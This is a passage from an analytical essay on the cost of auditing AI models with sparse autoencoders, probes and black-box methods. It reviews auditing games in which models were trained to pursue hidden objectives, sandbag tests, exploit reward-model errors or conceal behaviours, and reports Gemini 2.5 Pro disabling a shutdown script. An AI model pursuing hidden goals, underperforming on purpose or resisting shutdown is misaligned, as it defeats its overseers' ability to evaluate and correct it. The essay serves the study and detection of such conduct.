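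Wu and Che planted three odd objectives in Mistral 7B, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and ranked features by how much more active they were on transcripts that showed the behaviour than on ordinary ones. The feature for the planted objective always ranked first in their method, the residual SAE. It ranked twelfth on average in an SAE retrained for each target and ninth in a crosscoder (a shared feature set for two models). Wu and Che count 400 million training tokens per new target for each of the other two methods, and 52,622 tokens plus 360 transcripts for the residual SAE.

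Their count excludes the training of the shared features, in which four models each read 150 million tokens, for a total of 600 million token-readings. By this rough measure, auditing a single target would take more computation with the shared features than with a new SAE, but auditing two or more would take less. Excluding the training is therefore reasonable for a team that already has the shared features, but wrong for one deciding whether to build them.

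The accuracy comparison also depends on what Wu and Che held equal. They gave the retrained SAE 4,096 features to match the residual SAE, but the retrained SAE had to represent the whole model with those features, while the residual SAE followed another 65,536 features that represented everything ordinary. A larger retrained SAE might have ranked the planted objective higher. Because the ranking starts from transcripts that already show the behaviour, an auditor would first have to find prompts that produce it.

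Reuse also works less well for models that differ from the original four. When Wu and Che rebuilt activations from the shared features, Mistral's predictions changed about as much as those of the worst-fitting of the original four. The predictions of Qwen2.5 7B, which they tested with a second feature set trained without it, changed nearly three times as much as Mistral's.

#### Public SAEs

A free public SAE removes $F$ from the user's calculation. In the invented example, the SAE would then cost $1,667 per success from the first audit, and probing would cost more per success at every $n$. The user still has to spend some time setting up the SAE and checking that it fits the target model, and a careful comparison should include that time.

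For the field as a whole, $F$ is still $20,000, but $n$ becomes the total number of audits that all teams perform with the SAE. Thirty teams with two audits each would reach 60. If only five teams download it, the field has paid $2,000 in upfront cost for each of their ten audits, even though each team's choice to use it was sensible. A funder should therefore ask for evidence of how often people use public SAEs. Some people will also use them for other research, so it would be unfair to charge the whole upfront cost to audits.

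### When a tool runs on every query

White-box tools have their clearest compute advantage when $n$ is in the millions. An activation probe, for example, is a small classifier that reads a model's activations and detects one property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one trained weight for each entry of the activation vector. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results, averages these sums over the tokens and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads and classifies every conversation.

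Running a linear probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's defences against misuse. A forward pass through a separate one-billion-parameter classifier takes about two billion operations, over five thousand times as many. The probe needs so little compute because the main model has already computed the activations to answer the user.

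In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) compared how well probes and language-model classifiers detect conversations in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on separate datasets that included medical notes and mental-health discussions. The probes ranked conversations about as well as classifiers of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with roughly a millionth of the compute. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

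If each missed case is serious, no saving in compute makes up for it, so McKenzie and colleagues also tested a cascade, which runs the probe on every conversation and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When the language model alone beat the probe, the cascade typically matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. This comparison holds compute equal, which is the right choice for a service whose running costs are nearly all compute.

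Google DeepMind reached a similar result with its own product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers for cyberattack requests and combined false alarms and missed attacks into one error score, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily.

| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% |
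| Selected probe | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost, although the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but its error in their results is 2.50%, higher than both Flash's and Pro's. It is still a strong result for a probe to be nearly as accurate as the language models at a tiny fraction of the running cost.

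Good probes do take compute and effort to develop. The simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Training a better design on long prompts fixed most of this but took 22 times the resources, so the team developed new designs that could learn from short prompts. It trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best. McKenzie and colleagues point out that developers must also decide in advance which concepts to monitor and collect training data for each.

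Upfront costs hardly matter at this scale. If a probe costs $50,000 to develop and saves $0.0002 per query, it breaks even after 250 million queries, which a service handling ten million a day would reach in 25 days. Anthropic has reported savings of this kind from a working system. Its earlier classifiers added 23.7% to compute costs, and a new two-stage system that combines linear probes with separate classifiers reduced that to about 1% (*Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, 2026).

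The advantage depends on who is running the main model. McKenzie and colleagues assume that obtaining activations takes no extra compute, which is true for a developer already serving the model. An outside monitor would have to run Llama 3.3 70B up to layer 31 to obtain them, passing each token through about 27 billion parameters. That is over three times the work of running an 8-billion-parameter classifier. Developers can also reuse the model's computation by retraining only its final layer. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this beat separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size, while linear probes matched one 2% of its size.

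Success with probes also doesn't imply that SAEs will succeed in an audit. A probe detects something its makers have already named and illustrated with labelled examples, but an auditor often doesn't know what to look for. An auditor will also examine a given model a few dozen times at most.

### Whether to charge an immature tool its full cost

Researchers disagree about whether a tool still under development should have to justify the time and compute it currently takes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had moved away from its earlier goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks, argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that such a tool must beat the adequate method that takes the least time and compute. The team recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning first, and turning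 to more complicated methods only when these fail.

In the team's best example, it needed no white-box tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, told that it would shut down before finishing a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. White-box methods took a lot of time and compute to apply to such a large model, so the team read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. An SAE could hardly have improved on that answer, so the time and compute spent preparing one would have been wasted.

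The team's other evidence comes from its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It expected classifiers built from SAE features to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. When Anthropic wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising that it was being tested, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing interpretability methods on concrete tasks. The team still considers SAEs powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but it cut back its research on them because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

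One reason to charge less for work done in advance is that the time and compute it takes fall over time. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) examined a training method that makes SAEs more accurate but needs far more computation. Using it for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run, closed 20 to 50% of the gap in prediction loss between the original model and one running on the SAE's rebuilt activations, which is comparable to the benefit of using it throughout. Later teams can also reuse the layers and settings that an earlier team found to work, as happened between the two generations of Gemma Scope. If the first SAE project is charged in full for what later teams learn from it, it will nearly always lose the comparison.

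*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly complains that researchers who study a model's internals do extra work and are then compared with black-box methods that don't require it. Its author expects the surviving research to be whatever does best on a metric, even if it teaches nobody how the model works, and would rather researchers commit openly to either understanding the model or improving the metric. One commenter on the DeepMind post went further and doubted that anyone can identify the most important breakthroughs in advance, imagining Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical benefits of their theories before inventing them.

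The DeepMind team agrees that undirected research may produce the largest discoveries. It thinks some fraction of the field should pursue such research, and its members disagree about how much to support. But it believes researchers already do too much of this work because they enjoy it, and it suggests setting a limit, often about two weeks, after which the researcher must consciously decide whether to continue. The team also rejects the idea that practical tests don't measure understanding, since finding a model's hidden goal in an auditing game tests whether someone understands the model. It concedes that some solutions to one such game amounted to an elaborate text search through the training data. This supports the critics, because it shows that researchers can pass a test of understanding without understanding the model well.

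The team's strongest reply is that a more accurate SAE, or one that takes less compute to train, is a better use of the budget only if it also helps people find more flaws or find them faster. During 2024, SAEs reconstructed activations more and more accurately for a given number of active features, but the team could not tell what the improvement was good for. Karvonen's result is open to the same doubt because Karvonen measured prediction loss.

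The break-even formula narrows the disagreement. In the invented example, halving the SAE's upfront cost would cut the break-even number from 60 to 30, and also raising its success rate to 0.70 would cut it to 18. A funder who expects such progress can reasonably support the SAE even while no single user should build one. But lower upfront costs help only a tool that does better once built. If analysts with a finished SAE succeed no more often than analysts without one, and take as long, there is no break-even number, even at an upfront cost of one dollar. Supporters of such a tool need to predict better results as well as lower costs, and should say by when, because prompting is likely to improve in the meantime.

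Comparing tools that are already built, with equal analyst hours, is therefore a sensible first test of an immature tool, since it leaves out development. A tool that passes may still be too expensive for most users, and counting the upfront time and compute then shows how many audits would be needed to justify building it. The DeepMind team reasons similarly about people who already have expensive tools. It says that which methods count as simple depends on the researcher's situation, and that anyone with ready access to trained cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that span several layers, should use them as a standard tool.

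## Budgeting a study with human analysts

An experimenter who gives two groups of analysts equal hours still has to decide which time counts toward the budget. Some tools require most of their work before an audit, others require it during the audit, and some leave the analyst waiting for a computer, so this decision can favour one tool. The experimenter should fix the timing rules before anyone sees a target model, because a later change may help whichever tool is already ahead.

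### When the clock starts

Most studies start timing the analysts when they receive the target model. A team can write prompts, instructions for a judge model and code for probes before then, but it cannot train an SAE on a model it does not have. The SAE's training therefore counts against the analysts' hours, while writing the prompts beforehand does not. If the experimenter gives the target model to the SAE's builders a month early, the training does not count either. The two auditing games described below differ on this point.

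If the study's equal-hours rule excludes preparation, the builders should start early and log their hours separately. If the rule includes preparation, the training should count toward the cap.

Learning to use a tool also takes time. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of a program for browsing SAE features. Each participant joined a two-hour video call that began with an introduction to SAEs, a tutorial and practice on an example model. The participant then had 30 minutes to explore a model that sorts news articles by subject. Leaving lessons out of the timed task makes sense if people will use the tool for years, but for someone with two models to audit, an hour of lessons adds half an hour to each audit. The group without the SAE should get an equally long lesson in questioning models, or the SAE group will start with more practice.

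A third decision is whether to count the time an analyst spends waiting. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gave each human auditor 90 minutes and no cap on compute. The timer stopped while experiments or AI agents ran unattended and while the auditor wrote up findings. The researchers justify leaving compute uncapped by arguing that people would audit only a tiny share of such projects, so the audits would use little compute compared with the research itself.

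That is reasonable for a study of how well an auditor with ample resources can do. In a comparison of tools, it would favour any method that an analyst can delegate, since a hundred agents working overnight would use none of the 90 minutes. Experimenters should therefore log active time, elapsed time and compute for every analyst, and give all groups the same rule on AI assistance. Anthropic let the auditors in its 2025 game use Claude 3 models as they would a human research assistant, to write code or brainstorm, but not to process large numbers of texts.

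### Caps for people and caps for teams

A time cap can apply to each person or to a whole team, and a team's time can be measured in two ways. Researcher-hours add up everyone's work, which matters for salary costs. Serial hours count the time during which at least one member was working, which matters to a company with a release date. Four people who work together from nine to five use 32 researcher-hours but only 8 serial hours.

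Equal serial hours favour the larger team even if both use the same tool. Suppose that an analyst working alone has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in eight hours. If four such analysts work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^4 = 0.76.$$

Equal researcher-hours don't fully correct for differences in team size. One person with 32 hours can follow a lead for days, while four people with eight hours each may all read the same transcripts, or may each notice something the others missed. There is no fixed conversion between one person's hours and a team's, so the simplest solution is to have analysts work alone or in teams of equal size.

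### When to stop, and what to record after a failure

Analysts don't know whether their answers are right, and ending an audit when they find the correct one would tell them. Having analysts report at fixed times avoids this problem. The auditors in the sabotage study wrote up their findings after 30, 60 and 90 minutes. If graders who don't know which tool each analyst used mark every report, the experimenter learns how many analysts were right at each point.

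The cap should stay fixed once the study begins. If a struggling team gets an extra day, it has a larger budget than the others, and any success it has in that time is not comparable with theirs.

Some teams will reach the cap without an answer. If a team stops after 70 hours, the correct record is "not found within 70 hours" and the reason it stopped. Entering 70 hours as the discovery time would make the method look faster than it was, and dropping the team would make the method look more reliable than it was. Statistical methods for incomplete waiting times can use this record directly, and the section on measuring success relative to cost covers them.

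### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 game shows how much these rules matter. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective concerning reward models, which are trained to imitate human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during its training. The red team, the researchers who prepared the target, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They trained Haiku on artificial articles and papers about these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and to conceal why. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

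Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model. Three received its weights and samples of its training data, in which about one text in 10,000 was an artificial document about the errors. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API, the interface that outside customers use. A correct report had to name the cause of the model's behaviour and list more than 90% of the errors. Anthropic recorded when a team discovered that the model had learned about the errors, since the full list was easy to get after that. Anthropic didn't tell the teams about this measure, because explaining it would have revealed that there was one key fact to find.

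| Team | Access | Serial hours | Researcher-hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 1.5 | 1.5 | Found |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | 11 | 31 | Found |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | 6 | 10 | Found |
| 4 | API only, no training data | 14+ | 70+ | Not found |

On Team 1, one researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher then read through almost 200 of the SAE features most active at the full stop before finding one that responded to documents about errors in reward models.

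Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd behaviors. It found a feature that became active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and examined features with similar directions. These led it to some training examples with a leftover tag for hidden reasoning, which it used in prefilling attacks to find more odd behaviors. Finally, it put the whole list into one prompt, and the eighth most active feature was about errors in reward models.

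Team 3 had access to the model's weights but used only its inputs and outputs. The team started the model's answer with a phrase about what to avoid mentioning, sampled hundreds of continuations, and noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. Before searching the training data for those terms, the team searched for the full name of a fictional person from another training sample. This search found one of the red team's documents, which happened to mention a different fictional person with the same full name. Anthropic considers this route an accident of the set-up and believes the searches the team planned next would have succeeded immediately.

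The value of SAEs in these results depends on where the experimenter stops the clock.

| Cut-off in researcher-hours | Teams with SAEs that succeeded | Teams with data but no SAEs that succeeded | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | Only SAEs work |
| 10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | SAEs are unnecessary and may slow a team down |
| 31 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Both approaches work |

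Adding Team 4 to the teams without SAEs would change the last row to two of two teams with SAEs against one of two without, and SAEs would again seem to have an advantage. With so few teams, each row depends on one team's luck.

### What the hours leave out and mix together

Teams 1 and 2 could train SAEs before the game, and the table's hours exclude that work. Team 1 needed 8.5 fewer researcher-hours than Team 3. If preparing the SAEs took more staff time than that, a first-time user would have spent less time using Team 3's approach. The table also can't show how well the SAE teams would have done with a better SAE. After the game, the researchers found that SAEs trained only on the sample of general text had clearer features for the reward-model errors than the teams' SAEs, which were also trained on some chat data.

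All these SAEs were trained on text that included the artificial documents, whereas a ready-made public SAE would not be. A later experiment suggests that a public SAE may still be useful. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar hidden objective and applied Goodfire's SAE, which had never seen the documents. Simple black-box methods failed on this model. But one of the 20 SAE features most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn was also active when the model exploited an error and when it read the artificial documents. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an analyst might have dismissed it. The researchers ran no auditing game and don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

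The two SAE teams were originally one. On the first morning, a member in New York found the documents before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. Anthropic then put that person and anyone who had seen the solution on Team 1, and everyone else on Team 2. The 1.5 hours are the fastest result in the original group, and the 31 hours are how long the rest of the group took. Without the split, the table would have listed only the 1.5 hours for SAEs. Averaging the two times would not give a typical time for analysts with SAEs, because Anthropic divided the teams according to who had already found or seen the solution.

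Besides lacking SAEs, Team 4 differed from the other teams in that it worked outside Anthropic, had neither weights nor training data, and got one day instead of two for the second part of the game. The red team included it mainly to check that nobody could solve the task just by questioning the model. Anthropic thinks the lack of training data left Team 4 with too many possible explanations. For example, it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd behaviour directly.

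Team sizes varied too. Dividing researcher-hours by serial hours gives the average number of people at work, which was 2.8 for Team 2, 1.7 for Team 3 and about 5 for Team 4. Team 3 was about twice as fast as Team 2 in serial hours but three times as fast in researcher-hours. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

### A cheap search of the training data

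After the game, the researchers tested whether semantic search, a simpler tool, could have replaced the SAEs. Semantic search uses a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and then ranks documents by their similarity to a query. An artificial document ranked 20th when the researchers used Team 1's sentence as the query, and one ranked first when they used Team 2's list of oddities.

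This search takes little compute and requires no training or feature labeling. The search model has about 600 million parameters, and the data sample contained 4.5 million texts. If the texts averaged between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, processing them once would take roughly 4 to 30 GPU-hours at the rate assumed earlier and cost less than $100.

Semantic search also doesn't use the target model, yet it found the same documents as the SAE from the same sentence. The SAE may therefore simply have matched one text about misbehaving AI with another. Anthropic had first taken Team 1's success as a sign that the SAE revealed hidden knowledge in the model.

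The search does worse when the analyst starts from an example of the behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in an omelette and the analyst searches for that recipe, the search returns other recipes. But the features active while the model writes the recipe include some about errors in reward models. The teams' task in the second part of the game was to explain a similar case, in which the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself.

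| Starting point | Place of the first revealing document in the search | Place of a revealing SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1's sentence | 20 | 37 |
| Team 2's list of oddities | 1 | 8 |
| A poem with a verse about itself | Search fails | 51 |

The two columns don't measure the same work, since judging a feature means reading several passages. A feature's place in the list also depends on the SAE and on how the analyst ranks its features. The 37 comes from ranking features over the whole sentence, using the SAE the researchers used after the game. Team 1 had to look much further down its own list.

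SAEs can also reveal relevant information in text that has no content to search for, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. On that marker, 83 features were active more than 90% of the time, and two of them were about errors in reward models. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a feature to test whether it causes a behaviour. The results of that test were hard to interpret, because strengthening a relevant feature sometimes made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers did not understand why.

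In all these follow-up tests the researchers already knew the answer. After the game, they could easily recognise the 51st feature as the important one, which is much harder for an analyst who has read fifty others and doesn't know what to look for. A blinded analyst might also never think of the right search query. Anthropic concludes that interpretability can in principle be valuable in audits, but that only more blinded experiments could show whether it is in practice.

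The study did not include the comparison most relevant to choosing a tool. Team 3 had the training data and searched it by keyword, but no team started with a semantic search engine and the same hours as the SAE teams. Such a team might have finished within an hour. But it would have relied on a document that states the hidden objective outright, and a real model's training data may contain no such document.

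### The sandbagging game

The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research non-profit, set a firmer limit on hours in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged unless the input contained a password or other trigger. The rest were harmless decoys, some with distracting habits such as using double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

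The main game followed a 40-person-hour practice game and had two phases. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes for deception, without training the models. It then had 80 person-hours when it could also train them, for example on a correct answer to a test question, to see whether their scores jumped. The clock started when the models arrived, and the team could prepare for as long as it liked before then.

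The blue team lost both phases, but training helped it recognise a sandbagging model that it had earlier judged safe. Reading transcripts and prompting misled the team badly. The probes were more informative but raised false alarms. In analysis after the game, training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in score did not prove sandbagging.

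The blue team used the training methods last, on the same five models, after it had already spent 160 hours learning how each model behaved. The game therefore can't establish that training methods beat the others with half the hours. The team's earlier experience may have helped or hurt. Taylor and Bloom think that training might have been enough if the team had had more time and earlier methods had not already misled it. With only one team and one order, nobody can separate the effect of the training methods from the effect of using them last.

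The caps also applied to phases, not methods. Three kinds of method shared the first 160 hours, and the team relied mostly on transcripts and prompts because it didn't trust the probes enough. In the second phase, it ran out of time before it could train on every test, so it missed a model that this training would probably have exposed. The red team's rules, the blue team's preferences and the time limit all affected how thoroughly the team tried each method.

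The organisers also kept the phases separate to represent auditors with different levels of access. After seeing the first phase's results, they decided to allow training, but they didn't tell the blue team how it had done. Adapting the study this way works well for finding out how methods fail, which is what Taylor and colleagues think auditing games are good for. They say that ten models, counting the practice game, and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

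The blue team did not pursue SAEs because it had no access to the models before the clock started, and training an SAE for each one after that would have taken too much time and effort. Choosing a ready-made SAE would also have been difficult, because the team was forbidden to work out which public models the red team had started from. In Anthropic's game, the SAEs were trained in advance, which used none of the teams' hours.

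After the game, Taylor and colleagues applied Goodfire's public SAE to the two sandbagging models, both derived from Llama 3.3 70B. They found features related to errors, hedging and refusal, but ordinary Llama's most active feature on the same tests was also about refusing a request. They remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped. Taylor and Bloom describe the exploration as fairly quick, so its unclear result is weak evidence of what a trained SAE user could do in 160 hours.

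A fairer comparison of the two phases would need several teams and two sets of models. Half the teams would use probing and prompts on the first set, then training on the second. The other half would use training on the first set, then probing and prompts on the second. Each method would get the same number of hours, and going second would help or hurt both equally.

### A design that repairs these faults

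The following plan applies the same idea to SAEs. It compares three methods:

- behavioural probing with keyword search of the training data
- the same, plus semantic search of that data
- the same as the first, plus a finished SAE

The second and third methods each add one tool to the first, and every analyst has the same access to the model and its data. Semantic search is the baseline that takes less upfront time and compute than the SAE. If analysts with the SAE do better than those with keyword search but no better than those with semantic search, the SAE's extra upfront time and compute are not justified on these targets.

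The study has 32 analysts, who work alone and have at most eight hours per audit. Each analyst does three audits, each with a different method and target model. The experimenter randomizes the order of methods and the assignment of targets while keeping the numbers equal, so that analyst skill affects every method equally and no method always comes last. Analysts may not discuss the targets until everyone has finished.

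The study uses eight target models, six with a planted flaw and two without. Four analysts audit each target with each method, which makes 96 audits. The two clean targets show whether a tool leads people to report flaws that aren't there. Anthropic's 2025 game could not test this because it used only one model, which was flawed. In Anthropic's smaller 2026 game, a human auditor working with an automated one examined two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company.

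Before the study, each method's developers get up to 150 staff hours to prepare, and they log the hours and compute they use. They receive the original model from which all eight targets descend, but not the targets themselves, so a single SAE has to work for all eight. The developers of the probing method can use their hours to build a prompt library. Semantic search will probably need only a fraction of its 150 hours. With the logs, readers can compare the methods with or without preparation included.

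Analysts write a short answer after one, two, four and eight hours, and two graders mark each answer without knowing the method.

| Item | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons | 32 analysts × 3 methods × 2 hours | 192 |
| Audits | 96 audits × 8 hours | 768 |
| Grading | 384 answers × 2 graders × 5 minutes | 64 |
| Total | | 1,024 |

At $100 an hour, this comes to about $102,000. Preparation could add 450 hours, or $45,000, and making the targets would cost extra. The audits alone would take more than three times as many hours as the human part of a 2026 study, in which Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours each, or at most 224 hours in total, to find ways of correcting faults in models.

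Even this design can detect only large differences, because it provides just 24 audits of flawed models per method. If about half succeed, the standard error of the difference in success rate between two methods is 0.14, and the study would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.40 or more, such as 30% against 70%. Detecting a gap of 0.20 would take about 98 flawed-model audits per method, raising the total to roughly 4,200 hours, or $420,000, excluding preparation. These figures treat the audits as independent. Comparing each analyst's results across methods improves precision somewhat, while reusing a few targets makes it harder to generalise to other models.

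A small pilot should first check that the targets suit the cap. In Anthropic's game, only one of the three successful teams needed fewer than eight researcher-hours. If hardly anyone can solve the targets in eight hours, the experimenter will pay for 768 hours of auditing and learn almost nothing about which tool is better. Targets that everyone solves in the first hour are no more useful. The pilot analysts can't take part in the main study, because they will know the answers. As Sheshadri and colleagues point out, the inability to reuse analysts and the shortage of auditors limit every game played by people, which is a major reason to use AI agents instead.

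## Budgeting a study with AI investigator agents

Because an investigator agent starts each run with no memory of earlier runs, researchers can test every tool on the same target model without discoveries from one run helping the next. Software counts every token the agent writes and every prompt it sends, so researchers can give each tool the same token and prompt budget.

Repeatable runs also make mistakes easier to correct. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts from their first set of AuditBench targets. In about a fifth, the target model had continued past its answer and written the user's next message. The researchers traced the fault to some of their training data, fixed it, retrained the affected targets and repeated every experiment, which would have required new analysts in a study with human analysts.

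However, extra runs are no substitute for extra targets. AuditBench has 56 targets and 16 runs for each tool on each target, or 896 runs per tool. Some targets are much harder than others, so these runs are not independent trials. If they were, the standard error of a 35% success rate would be 1.6 percentage points. If success rates vary between targets with a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error for new targets of the same kind is at least $0.35/\sqrt{56}$, or 4.7 points, however many times the agent repeats each audit.

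### What an experimenter can cap

| Unit | What the cap limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | How much the agent writes, including its reasoning | Text the agent reads, and work done by its tools |
| Target queries | How many prompts the target answers | Extra information from each query, such as activations |
| Auxiliary-model calls | Help from other language models | Calls made before the run |
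| Tool calls | How often the agent uses a tool | The size of each call |
| Guesses | The number of chances to name the behaviour | How strong the evidence for each guess is |

No single cap covers everything, so the experimenter should log all five, along with GPU time and fees, and count each model's tokens separately. *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents protect private data, does this for the agent performing a task and the model auditing it. Auditing roughly doubled the total tokens, although the auditor used less than a quarter of them. Most of the increase came from the task agent, which had more text to reread at each step. Long tool outputs can raise an investigator agent's token count in the same way, even if the agent writes no more than before.

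### How AuditBench compares tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built their 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers used synthetic documents that describe the behaviour for half of the targets and chat transcripts that demonstrate it for the other half.

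They then trained every target to hide its behaviour, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the target on answers edited by another model to remove any confession. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid, and its targets confess less often.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool outputs, and then submits up to ten guesses. A run succeeds if a judge model classifies any of the guesses as describing the planted behaviour.

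| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues text that has no chat formatting. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. The scaffolded versions have a second language model write a varied batch of inputs, run the target on all of them and return the results to the agent. Nearly all of the gain comes from this scaffolding, since agents that had to write each input themselves did no better than the default.

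White-box tools helped on only one type of target:

| How the researchers trained the target | Average of five white-box tools compared with the default agent |
|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 6.7 points higher (46.9% against 40.2%) |
| Transcripts, then SFT | Within 1 point (both about 34%) |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts, then KTO | 3.8 points lower |

These differences average about zero. Honesty steering lowers the average considerably because it often made targets admit to faults they didn't have. The other four tools average about three points above the default agent. Activation oracles and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions did best, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of target.

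The targets' training should, if anything, have put black-box tools at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained the targets to resist prompts and prefills that draw out confessions but did nothing comparable against white-box tools. Still, the results apply to particular tools, and newer ones may do better. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces a white-box method that keeps only the strongest direction in the difference between the original and altered weights. This method greatly improved on earlier ones for document-trained targets but stayed near the baseline for transcript-trained ones. A black-box method in the same paper matched the white-box method's performance.

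SAEs made a large difference in one audit. The target, trained on documents and then with SFT, was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific laws. The default agent found this in 1 of 16 runs, and the agent with SAE features found it in 8. The features pointed to AI governance, so the agent asked about policy until the bias appeared. But the agent with activation oracles found it in 14 runs, and the agents with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion found it in 15 each. Comparing the SAE agent only with the default agent would have made SAEs look much more valuable than they were.

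The agent also couldn't choose which text to run the SAE on. The tool accepts no input and, for every target, returns a filtered list of features that were active on 50 fixed prompts. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, by contrast, analysts ran their SAEs on text they had chosen, including a list of the model's oddities. AuditBench therefore tests how useful a prepared SAE report is to an agent, and its results may understate what an interactive SAE could do.

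### What the token cap leaves out

The 25,000-token cap gives each agent the same amount of writing. It doesn't limit the work that tools do for the agent, which varies widely:

| Tool | Work outside the cap |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded black-box tools | For each call, another Haiku 4.5 writes 20 or 100 inputs and the target writes up to 128 tokens in reply to each |
| Petri | For each target, 106 seed instructions run three times each, with up to 15 turns per conversation and a judge model scoring the results |
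| Activation oracles | Training the oracle, then five queries at every token of 50 prompts |
| SAEs | Goodfire's training and labelling, then filtering of the features by Haiku 4.5 |
| Steering vectors | Computing a vector for each target, then a second, steered answer to every message |

Suppose an agent makes five large calls to a scaffolded tool. The target answers 500 prompts and may write 64,000 tokens. If the auxiliary model writes 60 tokens for each input, it writes 30,000 in total, more than the agent's entire allowance. Counting only the tokens Haiku writes, this run uses about as much compute as two default runs, and the target's 500 answers require additional compute.

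With 50-token prompts, activation oracles would need 12,500 queries per target. Petri produces about 318 conversations per target, in which the target may generate up to 4,770 replies. The agent then sees summaries of the 50 conversations that the judge scored as most concerning or bizarre. Sixteen runs share these conversations, which works out to about 300 replies per run. An auditor who examines a new model once would need all 4,770 for that one run.

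The appendices to AuditBench give detailed settings for each tool but no total for compute or fees, so readers can't calculate success per dollar from the published figures. Extra compute alone doesn't explain the ranking, because Petri used a great deal of it and still did worse than the default agent. Agents using Petri relied on its summaries and questioned the target about a third as often. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

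Agents may also leave a tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. In an earlier account of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues write that agents often used an effective tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. The experimenter should therefore report both how much each agent used and how much it was allowed. The main comparison should still include every run, because agents may turn to a tool only when they are stuck, so the runs that used it would contain an unusually large share of hard audits.

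### Equal budgets for tuning the tools

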